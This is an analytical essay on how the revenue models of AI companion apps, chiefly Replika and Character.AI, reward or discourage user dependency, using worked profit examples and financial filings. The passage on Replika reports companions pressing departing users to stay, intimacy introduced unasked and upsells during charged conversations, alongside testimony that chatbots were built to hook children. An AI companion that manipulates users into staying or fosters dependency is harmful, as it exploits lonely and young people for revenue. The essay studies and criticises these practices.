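# How the revenue models of AI companion apps reward or discourage user dependency

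## What companion apps sell and how each way of charging earns money

An AI companion app lets people hold a continuing conversation with one or more artificial characters for friendship, romance or role-play. The characters run on large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. A companion keeps a fixed personality, draws on earlier conversations and often messages the user first, whereas an exchange with a general assistant ends once it answers the question. California's 2025 law defines these products by whether they can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across multiple interactions, according to Rijo's *Explaining companion chatbot* (2026). Replika, launched in 2017, and Character.AI, which opened to the public in 2022, are among the better-known examples.

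Many companion apps are free to start, and the company earns money later from advertisers or the minority of users who pay. How it charges determines what it gains or loses when a user talks for another hour, stays another month or buys one more thing. This matters because some users come to rely on a companion more than they want to.

In *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues listed more than 130 companion apps and tested five of the most popular, from sign-up to cancelling a paid plan. Replika offers a single companion, an animated figure in a room that the user can decorate. Linky and HiWaifu have large catalogues of characters, many of them made by other users. The apps sell many of the same things, such as better chat models, generated pictures, extra characters, and items for the character to wear or own. In Paradot, a user who had been told that the character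 was forming memories clicked to see them and got a pitch to upgrade. The team classed this as a dark pattern, an interface that steers users towards choices that serve the company at their expense, and found many such patterns in all five apps. The test sessions were short and took place in November 2025, so they show how the apps approach new users but not what happens to those users later.

### The market in 2026

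The size of the companion app market is uncertain. Appfigures, a firm that estimates app-store revenue, told the news site TechCrunch that companion apps earned $82 million in the first half of 2025. Its count, republished by Appetizer Mobile (2025), covered 337 active, revenue-earning apps, 128 of them released that year. Rijo reports that 214 romance and adult companion apps earned $162.8 million in the first half of 2026. This figure deserves less weight because Rijo does not name its source, although it appears directly after an Appfigures count. If both figures are right, romance and adult apps alone earned about twice as much in the first half of 2026 as all companion apps did a year earlier, though some of the difference could come from a change in which apps were counted.

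Appfigures' revenue figures are estimates of what developers keep after Apple and Google take their fees, as Ariel explains in *Just how Big is the Market for AI Avatars?* (2025). Even good store estimates like these leave out advertising, which supplied close to half of Character.AI's revenue by August 2026, according to the sworn declaration that Rijo describes in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026). In the 2025 data, the top tenth of apps took 89% of store revenue.

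These sums are small compared with spending on generative AI as a whole. Sensor Tower (2026), another firm that estimates app use and spending, expected in-app purchases across all AI apps to pass $4 billion in the first half of 2026, roughly twenty-five times the romance and adult figure. But Americans spent about 580 million hours on companion apps in the first quarter of 2025, compared with 330 million on dating and social discovery platforms, according to a Sensor Tower estimate cited by DatingNews.

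The $82 million looks small relative to those hours. If American use held level through the spring, store revenue would come to only about seven cents an hour, even if Americans supplied the entire worldwide total. The two firms may not count the same apps, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### A cost for every reply

The cents an app earns per hour matter because each hour of use also costs the company money. On a social network, users write the posts, and showing an existing post to one more person costs very little, but a companion app has to compute a new reply for a single reader each time. The model processes the character's description and the conversation so far, then generates its reply a fragment of a word at a time on expensive graphics processors. This expense, called the inference cost, rises with use.

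The computing cost also tends to rise with the length of the relationship, because there is more conversation to process. The average message on Character.AI carried a history of 180 earlier messages, according to a June 2024 post by the company's engineers, reproduced in Park (2024), *Character.AI*. Engineers reduce this effect by storing intermediate results between turns, but those results take up scarce memory. AMD, which has a commercial interest as a chip maker, reports that Character.AI handles more than a billion queries a day and that processors had become its largest operating cost. AMD quotes a Character.AI executive describing a business "where inference is the operating budget".

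### Four ways of charging

A flat subscription is a fixed monthly or yearly fee, regardless of use. Per-message charging is any payment that rises with the number or quality of replies, whether the user pays directly or through credits. Advertising means a third party pays to reach the user. Rauh and colleagues saw a full-screen video advertisement every time they opened a chat in HiWaifu. Virtual goods are gifts, outfits, story chapters and similar items that users buy inside the app. Some companies sell them by random draw, where the user pays for a chance at an item of unknown value. Mobile game players know this as a loot box or gacha.

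Most companies mix these ways of charging, so the categories describe individual charges better than whole companies. A plan with a monthly allowance of pictures and paid top-ups beyond it is part subscription, part per-message charge. In-app currency makes income harder to classify. Users buy coins or gems with money or earn them by activity, and may spend them on a better reply in one app and a dress in another, so the income has to be classified by what the coins bought. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined had such a currency. They point out that it obscures how much real money a user has spent and tends to leave a small balance in the account, which gives the user a reason to come back.

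### Heavy use, compulsive use and dependency

A company can measure engagement (minutes, messages, sessions) and retention, the share of users or subscribers who are still there after a given period. Churn is the share who leave. The company can't tell from either engagement or retention whether users are glad of the time they spent. Three conditions that look alike in the data therefore need separate names.

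Heavy use refers only to the amount of use. Research on video games has for years distinguished highly engaged players from addicted ones. *Contextualising video game engagement and addiction in mental health* cites the argument that hours of play cannot separate the two groups, as well as studies that did separate them by health complaints and more severe psychiatric symptoms. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* likewise observes that similar amounts of companion use can go with casual enjoyment, a little extra reassurance, or a central role in how someone manages their emotions.

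Compulsive use is use beyond what the person, on reflection, wants. Even half an hour a night counts if the user keeps resolving to stop and failing. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) includes "compulsive return" among its categories of risky companion use. The category covers people who report trouble cutting down and who go back despite having tried to disengage or knowing the harm.

Dependency is reliance on the app that both is hard for the user to reduce and displaces other needs or relationships. A widower who talks to a companion every evening, but still sees his friends and could stop without much difficulty, is a heavy user but not a dependent one. Published definitions vary. *From Reliance to Overreliance* has a category of emotional dependence broad enough to include someone who merely acknowledges that the AI brings relief. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological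 correlates, measurement, and reported findings* uses the word dependence only for cases that involve either impaired control or functional harm.

The scoping review *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* notes that addiction to social chatbots has no official clinical diagnosis. Researchers have mostly borrowed their criteria from work on gaming, social media and internet use. Some people do describe themselves as addicted. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) sorted accounts from Reddit and found 125 cases of escapist role-play, in which users often preferred the fictional world to their own lives, 86 cases centred on a companion, and 13 of an "epistemic rabbit hole". People who post about an addiction already believe they have one, so these counts are evidence of the forms the problem takes but weak evidence of how common it is.

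### Profit per month and over a lifetime

What a company earns from one user in one month is

monthly profit = subscription fee + message charges + advertising income + purchases − inference cost

For most users several of these terms are zero. Over the whole time that a user stays, the total is

lifetime value = monthly profit ÷ (1 − monthly retention)

The division gives the average number of months a new user stays. If a share *r* of users remains from each month to the next, that average is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − *r*). Raising retention from 80% to 90% therefore doubles the average stay from five months to ten. The same ten-point gain adds more months the higher retention already is.

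The formula is a simplification, but it is good enough for comparing how a change in behaviour affects different kinds of income. It treats profit and retention as constant, although apps tend to lose most people early. It also leaves out store fees, salaries and the cost of acquiring the user, and it counts a dollar next year the same as a dollar today.

### A worked example

All the prices and rates that follow are invented. Suppose a user talks to a companion for 20 hours a month, and monthly retention among such users is 80%. The company then changes the character to make it harder to stop talking to, and use rises to 60 hours a month and retention to 90%. Computing costs $0.02 an hour throughout, so the inference cost per user rises from $0.40 to $1.20 a month. Sixty hours a month is about two hours a day, the average that Character.AI's chief executive gave for active users.

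Under a $10 subscription, the added 40 hours bring in no extra revenue and cost $0.80, so monthly profit falls from $9.60 to $8.80. But the user now stays ten months instead of five, so lifetime value rises from $48 to $88.

Advertising that earns $0.03 per hour of use leaves $0.01 after computing costs. At that rate, a user who spends 20 hours a month on the app brings in $0.20 a month, or $1 over five months, while one who spends 60 hours a month brings in $0.60 a month, or $6 over ten months.

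If a user pays for messages at a rate that works out to $0.30 an hour, the company's margin is $0.28 an hour. When use rises from 20 to 60 hours a month, monthly profit rises from $5.60 to $16.80. If the user also stays for 10 months instead of 5, lifetime value rises from $28 to $168.

For virtual goods, suppose 2% of users spend $150 a month each and the rest spend nothing, for an average of $3 a month per user. If the longer hours do not change anyone's spending, monthly profit per user falls from $2.60 to $1.80, but lifetime value still rises from $13 to $18.

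In each case, hours of use and retention changed together. The table shows lifetime value when only hours rise, when only retention rises, and when both rise.

| Way of charging | 20 hours, 80% retention | 60 hours, 80% retention | 20 hours, 90% retention | 60 hours, 90% retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription, $10 a month | $48 | $44 | $96 | $88 |
| Advertising, $0.03 an hour | $1 | $3 | $2 | $6 |
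| Messages, $0.30 an hour | $28 | $84 | $56 | $168 |
| Virtual goods, $3 a month on average | $13 | $9 | $26 | $18 |

The prices are made up, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. $168 is more than $88 only because I chose prices of 30 cents an hour and ten dollars a month.

### Hours, staying and spending

Advertising and per-message charges earn more when users spend more time in the app. If users triple their daily hours, their lifetime value triples, even if they don't remain users any longer. Better retention multiplies that gain.

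A subscription company earns money for as long as people stay subscribed. In the table, a subscription is most profitable when people keep the plan and talk for only 20 hours, and a subscriber who forgot about the app would be more profitable still. The company can still benefit from long hours if they keep people subscribed, because the hours are cheap to provide. In this example, retention has to rise only from 80% to about 81.7% to cover the cost of the extra 40 hours a month. The example assumes that hours and retention rise together, but whether hours cause retention is an empirical question. People also stay because they like the product, because they have paid for a year in advance, or because leaving is a nuisance. Rauh and colleagues found that four of the five apps they studied lacked clear information on how to unsubscribe.

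Virtual goods earn money when users buy them, and the average value per user hides large differences between users. Before the change, each of the two high spenders is worth $748 over five months, while each of the 98 others costs the company $2. After it, a high spender is worth $1,488 and everyone else costs $12. Longer use by people who don't buy only adds to the company's costs, unless it turns some of them into buyers. One more high spender in every hundred users, with hours and retention at their original levels, would raise the average lifetime value from $13 to $20.50. A company in this position has reason to care more about purchases, and about the few people who make large ones, than about hours of use.

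In all of these calculations, an hour that a user enjoyed earns the same as an hour the user had resolved not to spend on the app. Compulsive use appears as extra hours or purchases, and dependency appears mostly as retention, because people who can't easily leave tend to stay. The calculations therefore show what a company would gain from compulsive use or dependency, but establishing whether any company has tried to produce them requires other evidence.

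The results also depend on the price of computing. If an hour cost four cents instead of two, each hour of advertising would lose a cent, and the same change in behaviour would turn a loss of $1 per user into a loss of $6. The company would then do better if its users talked less. But computing has been getting cheaper. According to AMD, new processors cut Character.AI's cost per unit of text by half. In the example, halving the cost to one cent an hour would double the advertising margin from one cent an hour to two, and cut the subscription company's monthly loss on the extra hours from $0.80 to $0.40. Cheaper computing raises the profit or reduces the loss from an added hour under every way of charging.

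Free users add inference costs without paying subscription fees. Rijo cites research by the ad quality firm Deepsee.io that fewer than 5% of companion app users subscribe. If the invented app has 100 users and five of them pay $10 a month, the company makes a monthly profit of $10 when each user spends 20 hours a month on the app, but loses $70 when each spends 60. A company losing money this way can cap free messages, charge for them, or show advertisements to the other 95 users.

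## Replika: a flat subscription to a single companion

Replika lets people exchange text messages with a companion for free and charges a flat fee for romance, voice calls and better replies. Subscribers, rather than advertisers, cover most of the cost of free users. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the company and ran it until early 2025, argues that this aligns the company's interests with its users'. Her argument works well for hours of use, because the fee doesn't rise with them, but less well for attachment, because attached users renew their subscriptions.

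### Plans and prices

According to Replika's help centre, the main paid plan, Pro, lets the user set the companion's status to romantic partner, make background calls, role-play during voice calls and see "unblurred messages and photos". A higher plan, Ultra, is sold only as a yearly subscription. Replika promises Ultra subscribers replies that take more account of context, more emotional expression, and a list of saved memories that shows which ones the companion is using.

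Prices are harder to establish because they appear only inside the app and vary with region and promotions, according to eesel AI's *Replika AI pricing 2026* (2026). App Pricing Lab's *Replika*, a record of the app's App Store listing in spring 2026, gives monthly prices of $7.99 and $14.99 and yearly prices of $49.99 and $69.99, but doesn't match them to plans. At the higher price of each pair, a year costs less than five single months, so users who expect to stay five months or more have a reason to buy the full year.

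Replika also used to sell a lifetime plan, which cost about $300 in 2023, according to New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams*. The article also reported that most subscribers chose a romantic relationship. Replika has since stopped selling the plan, according to eesel AI, and the App Store no longer lists one. People who bought it keep it and get Ultra at no extra charge.

Replika also sells virtual goods, although analysts often describe it as subscription-only. The app has two currencies, gems and coins, and sells gems in packs costing from $0.99 to $19.99. Users spend gems and coins on clothes, changes of appearance and furniture for the companion's room, and Replika's *How do I buy things* also lists personality traits among the goods. Users can earn coins by talking to the companion until it reaches a new level, or by opening the app.

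### Subscribers and revenue

Replika is a private company, and the public figures on its users are incomplete. It had 2 million total users in March 2023, 250,000 of them paying, according to *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023). Four months later, the company reported 2 million active users and 500,000 subscribers in *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* (Kahn, 2023). Subscriptions may have doubled in that time, or the company may have counted differently.

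*Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue*, by the research firm Sacra, estimates Replika's annual revenue at $24 million to $30 million and its monthly users at roughly 2 million in early 2024. That revenue is reasonably consistent with 250,000 to 500,000 subscribers each paying $69.99 a year, which would bring in $17.5 million to $35 million. Sacra's estimates work out to $12 to $15 a year per monthly user, including those who don't pay.

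Replika now claims more than 42 million users worldwide. That figure probably counts everyone who ever signed up, because the company's earlier figure of 30 million covered the whole period since 2017. It is therefore a poor guide to current revenue.

Depending on the count, between an eighth and a quarter of Replika's users paid in 2023, while Deepsee.io puts the share for companion apps in general at under 5%. Sacra's explanation is that Replika asks for money before a habit has fully formed, so it earns more from each user but attracts fewer users.

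### What the fee rewards

Under a flat fee, Replika earns nothing extra when a subscriber sends another message, but it still pays to compute the reply. That cost has affected which models the company uses. In an early 2023 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, Kuyda said that the company had raised only $11 million, had been profitable since, and for a long time could not afford a much larger model. It was then moving free users to a model with 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and subscribers to one with 175 billion. Larger models generally cost more per reply, so the company was reserving its most expensive replies for subscribers.

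Heavy use was already common. Kuyda said that people who wrote to Replika on a given day sent an average of 100 messages, and that many sent thousands. She was "not super proud" of this, and the company tried to reduce it. After 50 messages, the companion would act tired and users would stop earning experience points, though they could keep talking. Concern for users or concern about computing costs could explain the change.

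Replika does encourage people to come back, though. Replika's *Gems Coins* describes a reward for opening the app each day and a surprise from the store on the seventh day in a row, after which the count restarts. Short daily visits are close to ideal for a subscription business, because a daily habit probably makes renewal more likely, while a fifth hour of use in one evening mostly adds to the company's costs.

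Attachment earns Replika money when it leads subscribers to renew. By the retention formula given earlier, a subscriber paying $69.99 a year is worth $140 before costs at a hypothetical renewal rate of 50%, and $280 at a hypothetical rate of 75%. The company therefore benefits from anything that raises the renewal rate, whether a better product, a charge the subscriber fails to notice, or a bond the subscriber cannot face breaking.

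The lifetime plan costs $300, which equals the total annual fees expected from a subscriber with about a 77% chance of renewing each year. If a buyer is less likely than that to renew, the company earns more by selling them the lifetime plan. The company therefore has a reason to offer it when users feel most certain that the relationship will last.

After selling a lifetime plan, the company no longer has to persuade that user to renew. Further attachment brings in no more subscription fees, and each conversation adds a small cost. At the two cents an hour used in the earlier example, $300 covers 15,000 hours, or about twenty years at two hours a day. The company could still hope for gem purchases and recommendations to friends, but it would lose no subscription fees if the user drifted away or the companion got worse. A lifetime plan therefore removes a reason to foster dependency, but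 also one of the main reasons to keep the product good.

### Kuyda's case for subscriptions

In Masters of Scale's *Replika is building your next friend*, Kuyda warns that a companion built to hold people's attention, or to make them buy things or vote a certain way, uses them for somebody else's purposes. She compares heavy involvement with such a companion to a codependent relationship. She proposes that users pay "and not be the product", since otherwise the incentives would be "completely misaligned".

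Kahn reports a more specific version of the same argument from Kuyda, who said that because Replika made its money from subscriptions, it did not try to maximise engagement. She said it monitored whether users reported feeling happier or less lonely, and nudged them to go out and meet real people. She called keeping users on an app for as long as possible "really dangerous". By August 2025, when she no longer ran the company, she wanted advertising banned as a business model for AI companions, according to TBPN Digest's *Replika's Eugenia Kuyda on the GPT-4o deprecation backlash* (2025). Replika still markets itself this way under her successor, Dmytro Klochko. Its 2026 App Store description promises suggestions to contact a friend or take a walk.

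The earlier arithmetic supports her point about hours. But a subscription gives a company a reason to do what is good for users only if they cancel when the product stops helping them. That is a fair assumption for a newspaper or a music service. It is least reliable for dependent users, who may believe the app is bad for them and renew anyway.

If a lonely user gained confidence, made friends and no longer needed a companion, Replika would lose a subscriber, yet by Kuyda's preferred measure, which she calls human flourishing, this would be a success. She seems to have recognized this conflict, because her long-term plan was to replace subscriptions with donations, on a sliding scale based on how helpful the user had found the companion. Someone who had recovered could then give generously when leaving. But the most attached users might also give the most, and Replika still charges by subscription.

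Replika's training methods give her account some support. According to the *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, the company told the regulator that it used reactions such as "love" or "meaningless", ratings of whether a conversation left the user happy or sad, and short snippets of text for context. None of these signals measures time spent. But a user's approval of a message is weak evidence that the relationship is doing them good. Kuyda said that too much training on feedback had made the replies brief, because users liked "shorter, sweeter messages". Training a companion to please people in the moment may also make it harder to give up.

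The flat fee also hasn't stopped Replika from using pressure tactics. Rauh and colleagues found dark patterns in all five apps they tested, including Replika, and in experiments on goodbye messages, Replika's companions sometimes pressed departing users to stay.

### The removal of erotic role-play

In early February 2023, Replika stopped its companions from engaging in erotic role-play. Mozilla Foundation's *Replika* reports that the paid version had unlocked it until then. The company was therefore taking away something many subscribers thought they had bought.

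Tong describes Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver who had spent three years with a companion called Lily Rose and had "married" her in the app. After she began to rebuff him, he called her "a shell of her former self". Another user said the company had in effect lobotomised his Replika. Users wrote eulogies for their partners on the app's unofficial forum, and PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial* reports that they described these relationships as lifelines for their mental health.

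Accounts differ on whether sex was part of the business model. Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, told Tong that the company put more emphasis on sexual content once it realised this could increase subscriptions. He had worked there for seven years but by then ran another chatbot company. Kuyda denied that Replika had lured users with promises of sex. She acknowledged that it had briefly run advertisements for "NSFW" pictures, but said that most of its advertising presented a helpful friend and that the company had never promised adult content.

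If Rodichev is right, Replika gave up something that sold subscriptions, and a wish for more revenue cannot explain the decision. Kuyda said that she wanted to set safety and ethical standards, and that neither investors nor the Italian authority, which acted against the app that same month, had prompted it. A revenue motive better explains the partial reversal. By the end of March the company had restored sexual conversations, but only for people who were active users on 1 February. These users were the most likely to cancel over the loss of the feature, but they were also the people its loss had hurt, so sympathy would have led to the same policy. Later that year the company launched a separate brand, Blush, for romantic and sexual relationships.

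The episode shows a limit to subscribers' ability to discipline a company by leaving. Anyone on a yearly plan had already paid, so Replika could lose no subscription revenue from them until the next renewal. Leaving also would not have brought Lily Rose back. A listener who quits a music service can find the same songs elsewhere, but a companion with three years of shared history exists only in one company's app. This gives the company some power over its users, even if it has no wish to exploit that power.

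This kind of grief is clearer evidence of attachment than of dependency. Butterworth said the worst part was the isolation, because he could not tell anyone around him what he was mourning. Yet he was married throughout, and while looking for explanations online he met and began messaging a woman who had lost her own chatbot. The users reporters found were also those upset enough to post about their loss, and it is unknown how many subscribers did not mind or cancelled without comment.

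### The American complaint and the Italian fine

In January 2025 three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate Replika. They alleged that the company used deceptive marketing to reach vulnerable people and designed its companions to encourage emotional dependence. They said its practices included offering a paid upgrade during emotionally or sexually charged conversations. The Commission has no duty to act on such a complaint.

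This complaint bears directly on revenue, because it concerns the moment when a free user becomes a subscriber. Kuyda's argument barely covers that moment. The Pro features include unblurred messages and photos, so some free users must be receiving blurred ones. The companion sends something that looks intimate, and the user has to subscribe to see it. Rana el Kaliouby, who hosts the Masters of Scale interview, had a milder experience when she tried the app beforehand. She asked for a friend modelled on the fictional detective Nancy Drew, and got a blonde in a revealing red outfit who sent her a voice note about how intimate the conversation felt. One person's trial cannot establish a sales strategy, but it does show that the app, which charges for romance, can introduce it when the user hasn't asked for it.

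The Italian case concerned data protection. On 2 February 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered Luka, the company behind Replika, to stop processing the data of people in Italy. In April 2025 it found that, at the time of that order, Luka had not identified the legal basis for its processing, had given users an inadequate privacy notice and had no system for checking ages. It fined Luka €5 million, according to a summary by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, *AI*, 2025). When the Garante announced the fine, it noted a pending appeal and opened a new inquiry into how Luka trains its model (Garante, *AI*, 2025).

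None of these findings depends on how Replika charges or how long people talk to it. The fine equals roughly a fifth of Sacra's estimate of annual revenue. That is a serious expense for a small company, but it doesn't change the return on an attached subscriber. Payment came up in the case mainly as a safeguard. Luka told the Garante that it kept all adult content behind a paywall, out of reach of minors. For Italy it proposed a free version and a paid version with romantic but not sexual content, and said that the payment card would serve as a further check on age. The paywall also brings in subscriptions from adults who want a romantic companion.

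### Subscribers who barely use what they pay for

It is well documented that companies charging flat fees also make money from customers who use a service too little to justify the price, which doesn't depend on attachment. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) compared the contracts chosen by 7,752 members of three American health clubs with their daily attendance over three years. Members who paid a flat monthly fee of more than $70 went about 4.3 times a month, so they paid over $17 a visit when a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 a visit. On average, they missed out on $600 in savings over their membership.

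Gym members on the monthly contract paid extra to be able to cancel at any time, yet they were 17% more likely to stay beyond a year than members who had committed to a full year. The monthly contract renewed automatically unless the member cancelled, whereas the yearly one expired. DellaVigna and Malmendier's leading explanation is that people are overconfident about how much they will exercise and how promptly they will cancel.

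*Selling Subscriptions*, a paper by Einav, Klopack and Mahoney first circulated in 2023, measured how much this kind of inertia earns sellers. It used a large payment card network's records for ten popular subscription services. When a bank replaces a lost or expired card, subscribers often have to enter the new details to keep a service, so they must make a decision that automatic renewal otherwise lets them avoid. Cancellations rose sharply in the months when this happened, and the researchers used the size of the rise to estimate how many subscribers were not paying attention the rest of the time. They found that inattention raised sellers' revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service, compared with what sellers would earn if all subscribers were fully attentive.

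Neither study covers companion apps, but the same incentive applies to them. In the earlier worked example, too, the most profitable subscriber was one who had forgotten the app. Replika's yearly plan is especially easy to forget because the charge appears on a bank statement only once a year.

Companies profit from forgotten subscriptions and from dependency in opposite ways. A gym member who has forgotten his subscription uses the service less than he meant to, and would probably cancel if someone reminded him of the fee. A dependent user of a companion app finds it hard to cut back and would keep paying after the same reminder. A company therefore benefits from staying in contact with dependent users, but a daily reward or a message from the companion would remind a forgetful user of a subscription he no longer wants. Clear renewal notices and easy cancellation would cut income from forgotten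 subscriptions a good deal, and income from dependency much less.

Replika's published subscriber totals include both people who have forgotten their plan and people who can't do without their companion, so they don't reveal how much the company earns from each group. Kuyda's average of 100 messages a day doesn't help, because it covers only people who wrote that day. Data on what subscribers do when their payment cards are replaced might help. Someone who had forgotten about Replika would let the plan lapse, while someone who couldn't do without it would probably enter the new card number promptly.

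## Character.AI: free chat funded by subscriptions and advertising

Character.AI let everyone chat without limit with a large catalogue of characters, and charged only people who wanted faster service or more features. Users came to spend about two hours a day in the app. On 12 October 2026 its owner, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, a US procedure that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its sale or reorganisation. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed.

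The main evidence on Character.AI's finances is a sworn declaration by its chief executive, Colin Adams (Document 18 in case 26-11603, Delaware bankruptcy court), which Rijo describes at length. Adams is a restructuring adviser who took over after Disney hired his predecessor, so he was mostly describing years when someone else ran the company. Because he was also trying to sell the app, his revenue and cost figures, which bidders and creditors would want to check, deserve more trust than his description of how many people use it and for how long.

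### From free chat to a $9.99 plan

The paid plan, at $9.99 a month, mainly offered shorter waits. In a 2026 complaint against the company, the Pennsylvania Department of State says subscribers got priority access, shorter "slow mode" delays and the ability to skip waiting rooms. Park also lists voice calls and early access to new features. Free users could already chat, so much of what subscribers paid for was relief from the crowding that free users caused. Replika gave users a stronger reason to subscribe, because those who wanted a romantic partner there had to pay.

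Subscriptions brought in about $0.6 million in January 2024 and $2.8 million in August 2026. Adams credits the growth partly to more marketing. If every subscriber paid full price, the August figure would represent about 280,000 subscribers, or 2.3% of monthly users. The share of Replika's users who subscribed in 2023 was at least five times as high.

Character.AI spent far more on computing than subscribers paid. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays the news site 404 Media's reading of the declaration, puts the computing bill at $13.8 million a month in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025. The bill for January to August 2026 was $56.1 million, or about $7 million a month. Some of the early spending went to developing the company's own models rather than answering users. The company later switched to adapting open-weight models, which other developers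 publish for anyone to run, and moved its work to cheaper processors.

In mid-2025 the company began showing ads. Park mentions Yelp and Webtoon among the early advertisers, whose ads appeared in the app's social feed. Advertising revenue was about $0.5 million in July 2025, the first full month. In March 2026 the company signed a new revenue-sharing deal with a large advertising provider, and by August advertising brought in $2.5 million.

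| | Subscriptions, monthly | Advertising, monthly | Computing, monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $0.6m | none | $13.8m (2024) |
| July 2025 | about $2.0m | $0.5m | $10m (2025) |
| August 2026 | $2.8m | $2.5m | $7.0m (January–August 2026) |

The subscription figure for July 2025 is the least certain in the table. It is Sacra's estimate of the company's annualized revenue that month, $30 million, minus advertising. The company introduced in-app purchases in early 2026, but subscriptions and advertising account for all of August's $5.3 million, so purchases either brought in very little or are counted under another heading.

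### Revenue and computing cost per user

Adams puts the number of monthly users at about 12 million. Revenue in August 2026 was therefore about 44 cents per user.

Revenue of $5.3 million and a loss of $8 million to $9 million imply total costs of $13.3 million to $14.3 million. Computing made up about 45% of costs, according to Rijo. If that share held in August, the computing bill was $6.0 million to $6.4 million, or 50 to 54 cents per user. The average computing bill for the first eight months of 2026 gives 58 cents per user.

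The number of users is doubtful. Rijo points out that the same declaration also mentions "tens of millions of users", and that another filing gives a total of about 163 million current and past users. If the app had 20 million monthly users, revenue would fall to about 27 cents per user and computing costs to between 30 and 32 cents. But the company took in between 76 and 89 cents for each dollar it spent on computing, and that ratio doesn't depend on the number of users.

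The figure of 120 minutes a day is harder to use because Adams gives it as an average for "active users", which could mean everyone who opens the app in a month or only those who open it on a given day. If it means monthly users, 12 million people each spend 60 hours a month on the app, and an hour of chat costs a little under one cent to compute. If it means daily users, and a quarter of monthly users open the app on a typical day, an hour costs about three and a half cents. It is also unclear whether the company measured the average before or after it stopped minors from using open-ended chat.

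### Who cost the company money

These averages combine two very different groups, subscribers and free users. A subscriber who talks for two hours a day costs between 50 cents and a little over $2 a month to serve, depending on which reading of the time figure is right. Even at six hours a day, the cost would stay below $7 a month, less than the $9.99 monthly fee. Subscribers may get more expensive replies than free users, but the company probably made money on most subscribers, including heavy users.

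The company's losses came from its free users. If subscribers see no advertisements, each of the roughly 11.7 million free users brought in about 21 cents in August. If free users cost the average amount to serve, the company lost around 30 cents on each of them, or about $3.5 million in total. The profit on subscribers covered most of that loss, leaving nothing for salaries.

The company may not have lost money on every extra hour of free chat, because some of its computing costs would have stayed the same if people had talked a little less. These included the cost of adapting models and of rented processors that sat idle at quiet times. Advertising covered roughly 40% of the computing bill, so an extra hour that brought in as much advertising revenue as any other would have paid for itself only if it added less than about 40% of the average hourly cost. That is possible at four in the morning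 but unlikely at the busiest times, when the company had been putting people in waiting rooms.

On average, though, each hour of free use lost money, the reverse of the advertising case in the earlier worked example.

The company's finances were improving quickly. In January 2024, subscriptions covered about 4% of that year's average computing bill. By August 2026, total revenue covered more than three-quarters of the bill. Revenue per monthly user had more than tripled from about 12.5 cents in mid-2025, assuming the company still had in July the 20 million users it reported that February. Another year of the same trends could have made the average hour of chat profitable before costs other than computing. Character.AI is therefore good evidence that intense use can be unprofitable at 2026 prices, but not that it will remain unprofitable.

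### What advertising changed

Before mid-2025, free chat brought in no money directly. Character.AI could earn from free users only by turning them into subscribers, and at busy times it had a reason to want them to chat less. Waiting rooms held down the computing bill and made the paid plan more attractive.

Advertising let the company earn revenue from those same hours, so keeping free users in a waiting room or otherwise limiting their use now meant giving up some of that revenue. At August's rates, the revenue was usually less than the cost, so long free sessions still tended to lose money, but less than they would have without advertising. With use unchanged, closing the whole gap through advertising alone would have required about $11 million a month in advertising revenue, more than four times what the company had.

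Advertising also gave the company a reason to move users from conversation to the social feed, where it didn't have to generate replies. That might weaken their attachment to a particular character while keeping them on the app just as long. It is unknown whether users moved to the feed.

Cost-cutting also affected the product. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, describes the company as having "enshittified" its app. The term is internet slang for making a service worse to get more money out of it. His wording is harsh, but the company does face a conflict, because cheaper models reduce the cost of long conversations but make them less appealing if users notice the difference.

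### Why the company wanted so much use

If free users lost money, investors largely explain why the company still wanted so many of them. According to Koebler, a $150 million funding round in 2023, led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, valued Character.AI at $1 billion. That is about 140 times its annualized subscription revenue in January 2024. Investors were paying for something other than current revenue, and the company's most visible asset was a large audience that spent hours a day in the app.

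The company also expected to make more from that audience later. In 2025 it hoped to reach $50 million in yearly revenue by December, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. Its August 2026 revenue was equivalent to about $64 million a year, so the expectation was not unrealistic. But the company had to stay in business until revenue caught up with costs. From January 2024 to August 2026 it spent about $342 million on computing, far more than the $193 million that Sacra reports it had raised from investors.

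Megan Garcia, whose teenage son died by suicide after using the app, argued in testimony to the US Senate that AI companies see children's emotional dependence as a route to market dominance (Garcia, 2025). She said that they had deliberately built chatbots to hook children, with human-like mannerisms, constant validation, long conversations and a detailed memory of the user. The Kentucky Attorney General alleged in a January 2026 lawsuit that the design of the characters put engagement ahead of children's wellbeing.

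The accounts rule out the simplest version of the charge, that the company made a steady profit from children who couldn't stop talking, but they can't show what it intended. Long conversations and detailed memories raise the cost of each reply, so a company concerned only with this month's profit would have limited both for free users. But a company that relies on investment can gain from dependency without earning anything from it, if investors treat the hours users spend chatting as a sign of future revenue. The same features also make a companion more enjoyable, so the company would have had reason to build them even if no user became dependent.

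### The lawsuits and the ban on open-ended chat for minors

In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), its announcement of the filing, the company blamed its failure on "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds." These affected its finances in different ways.

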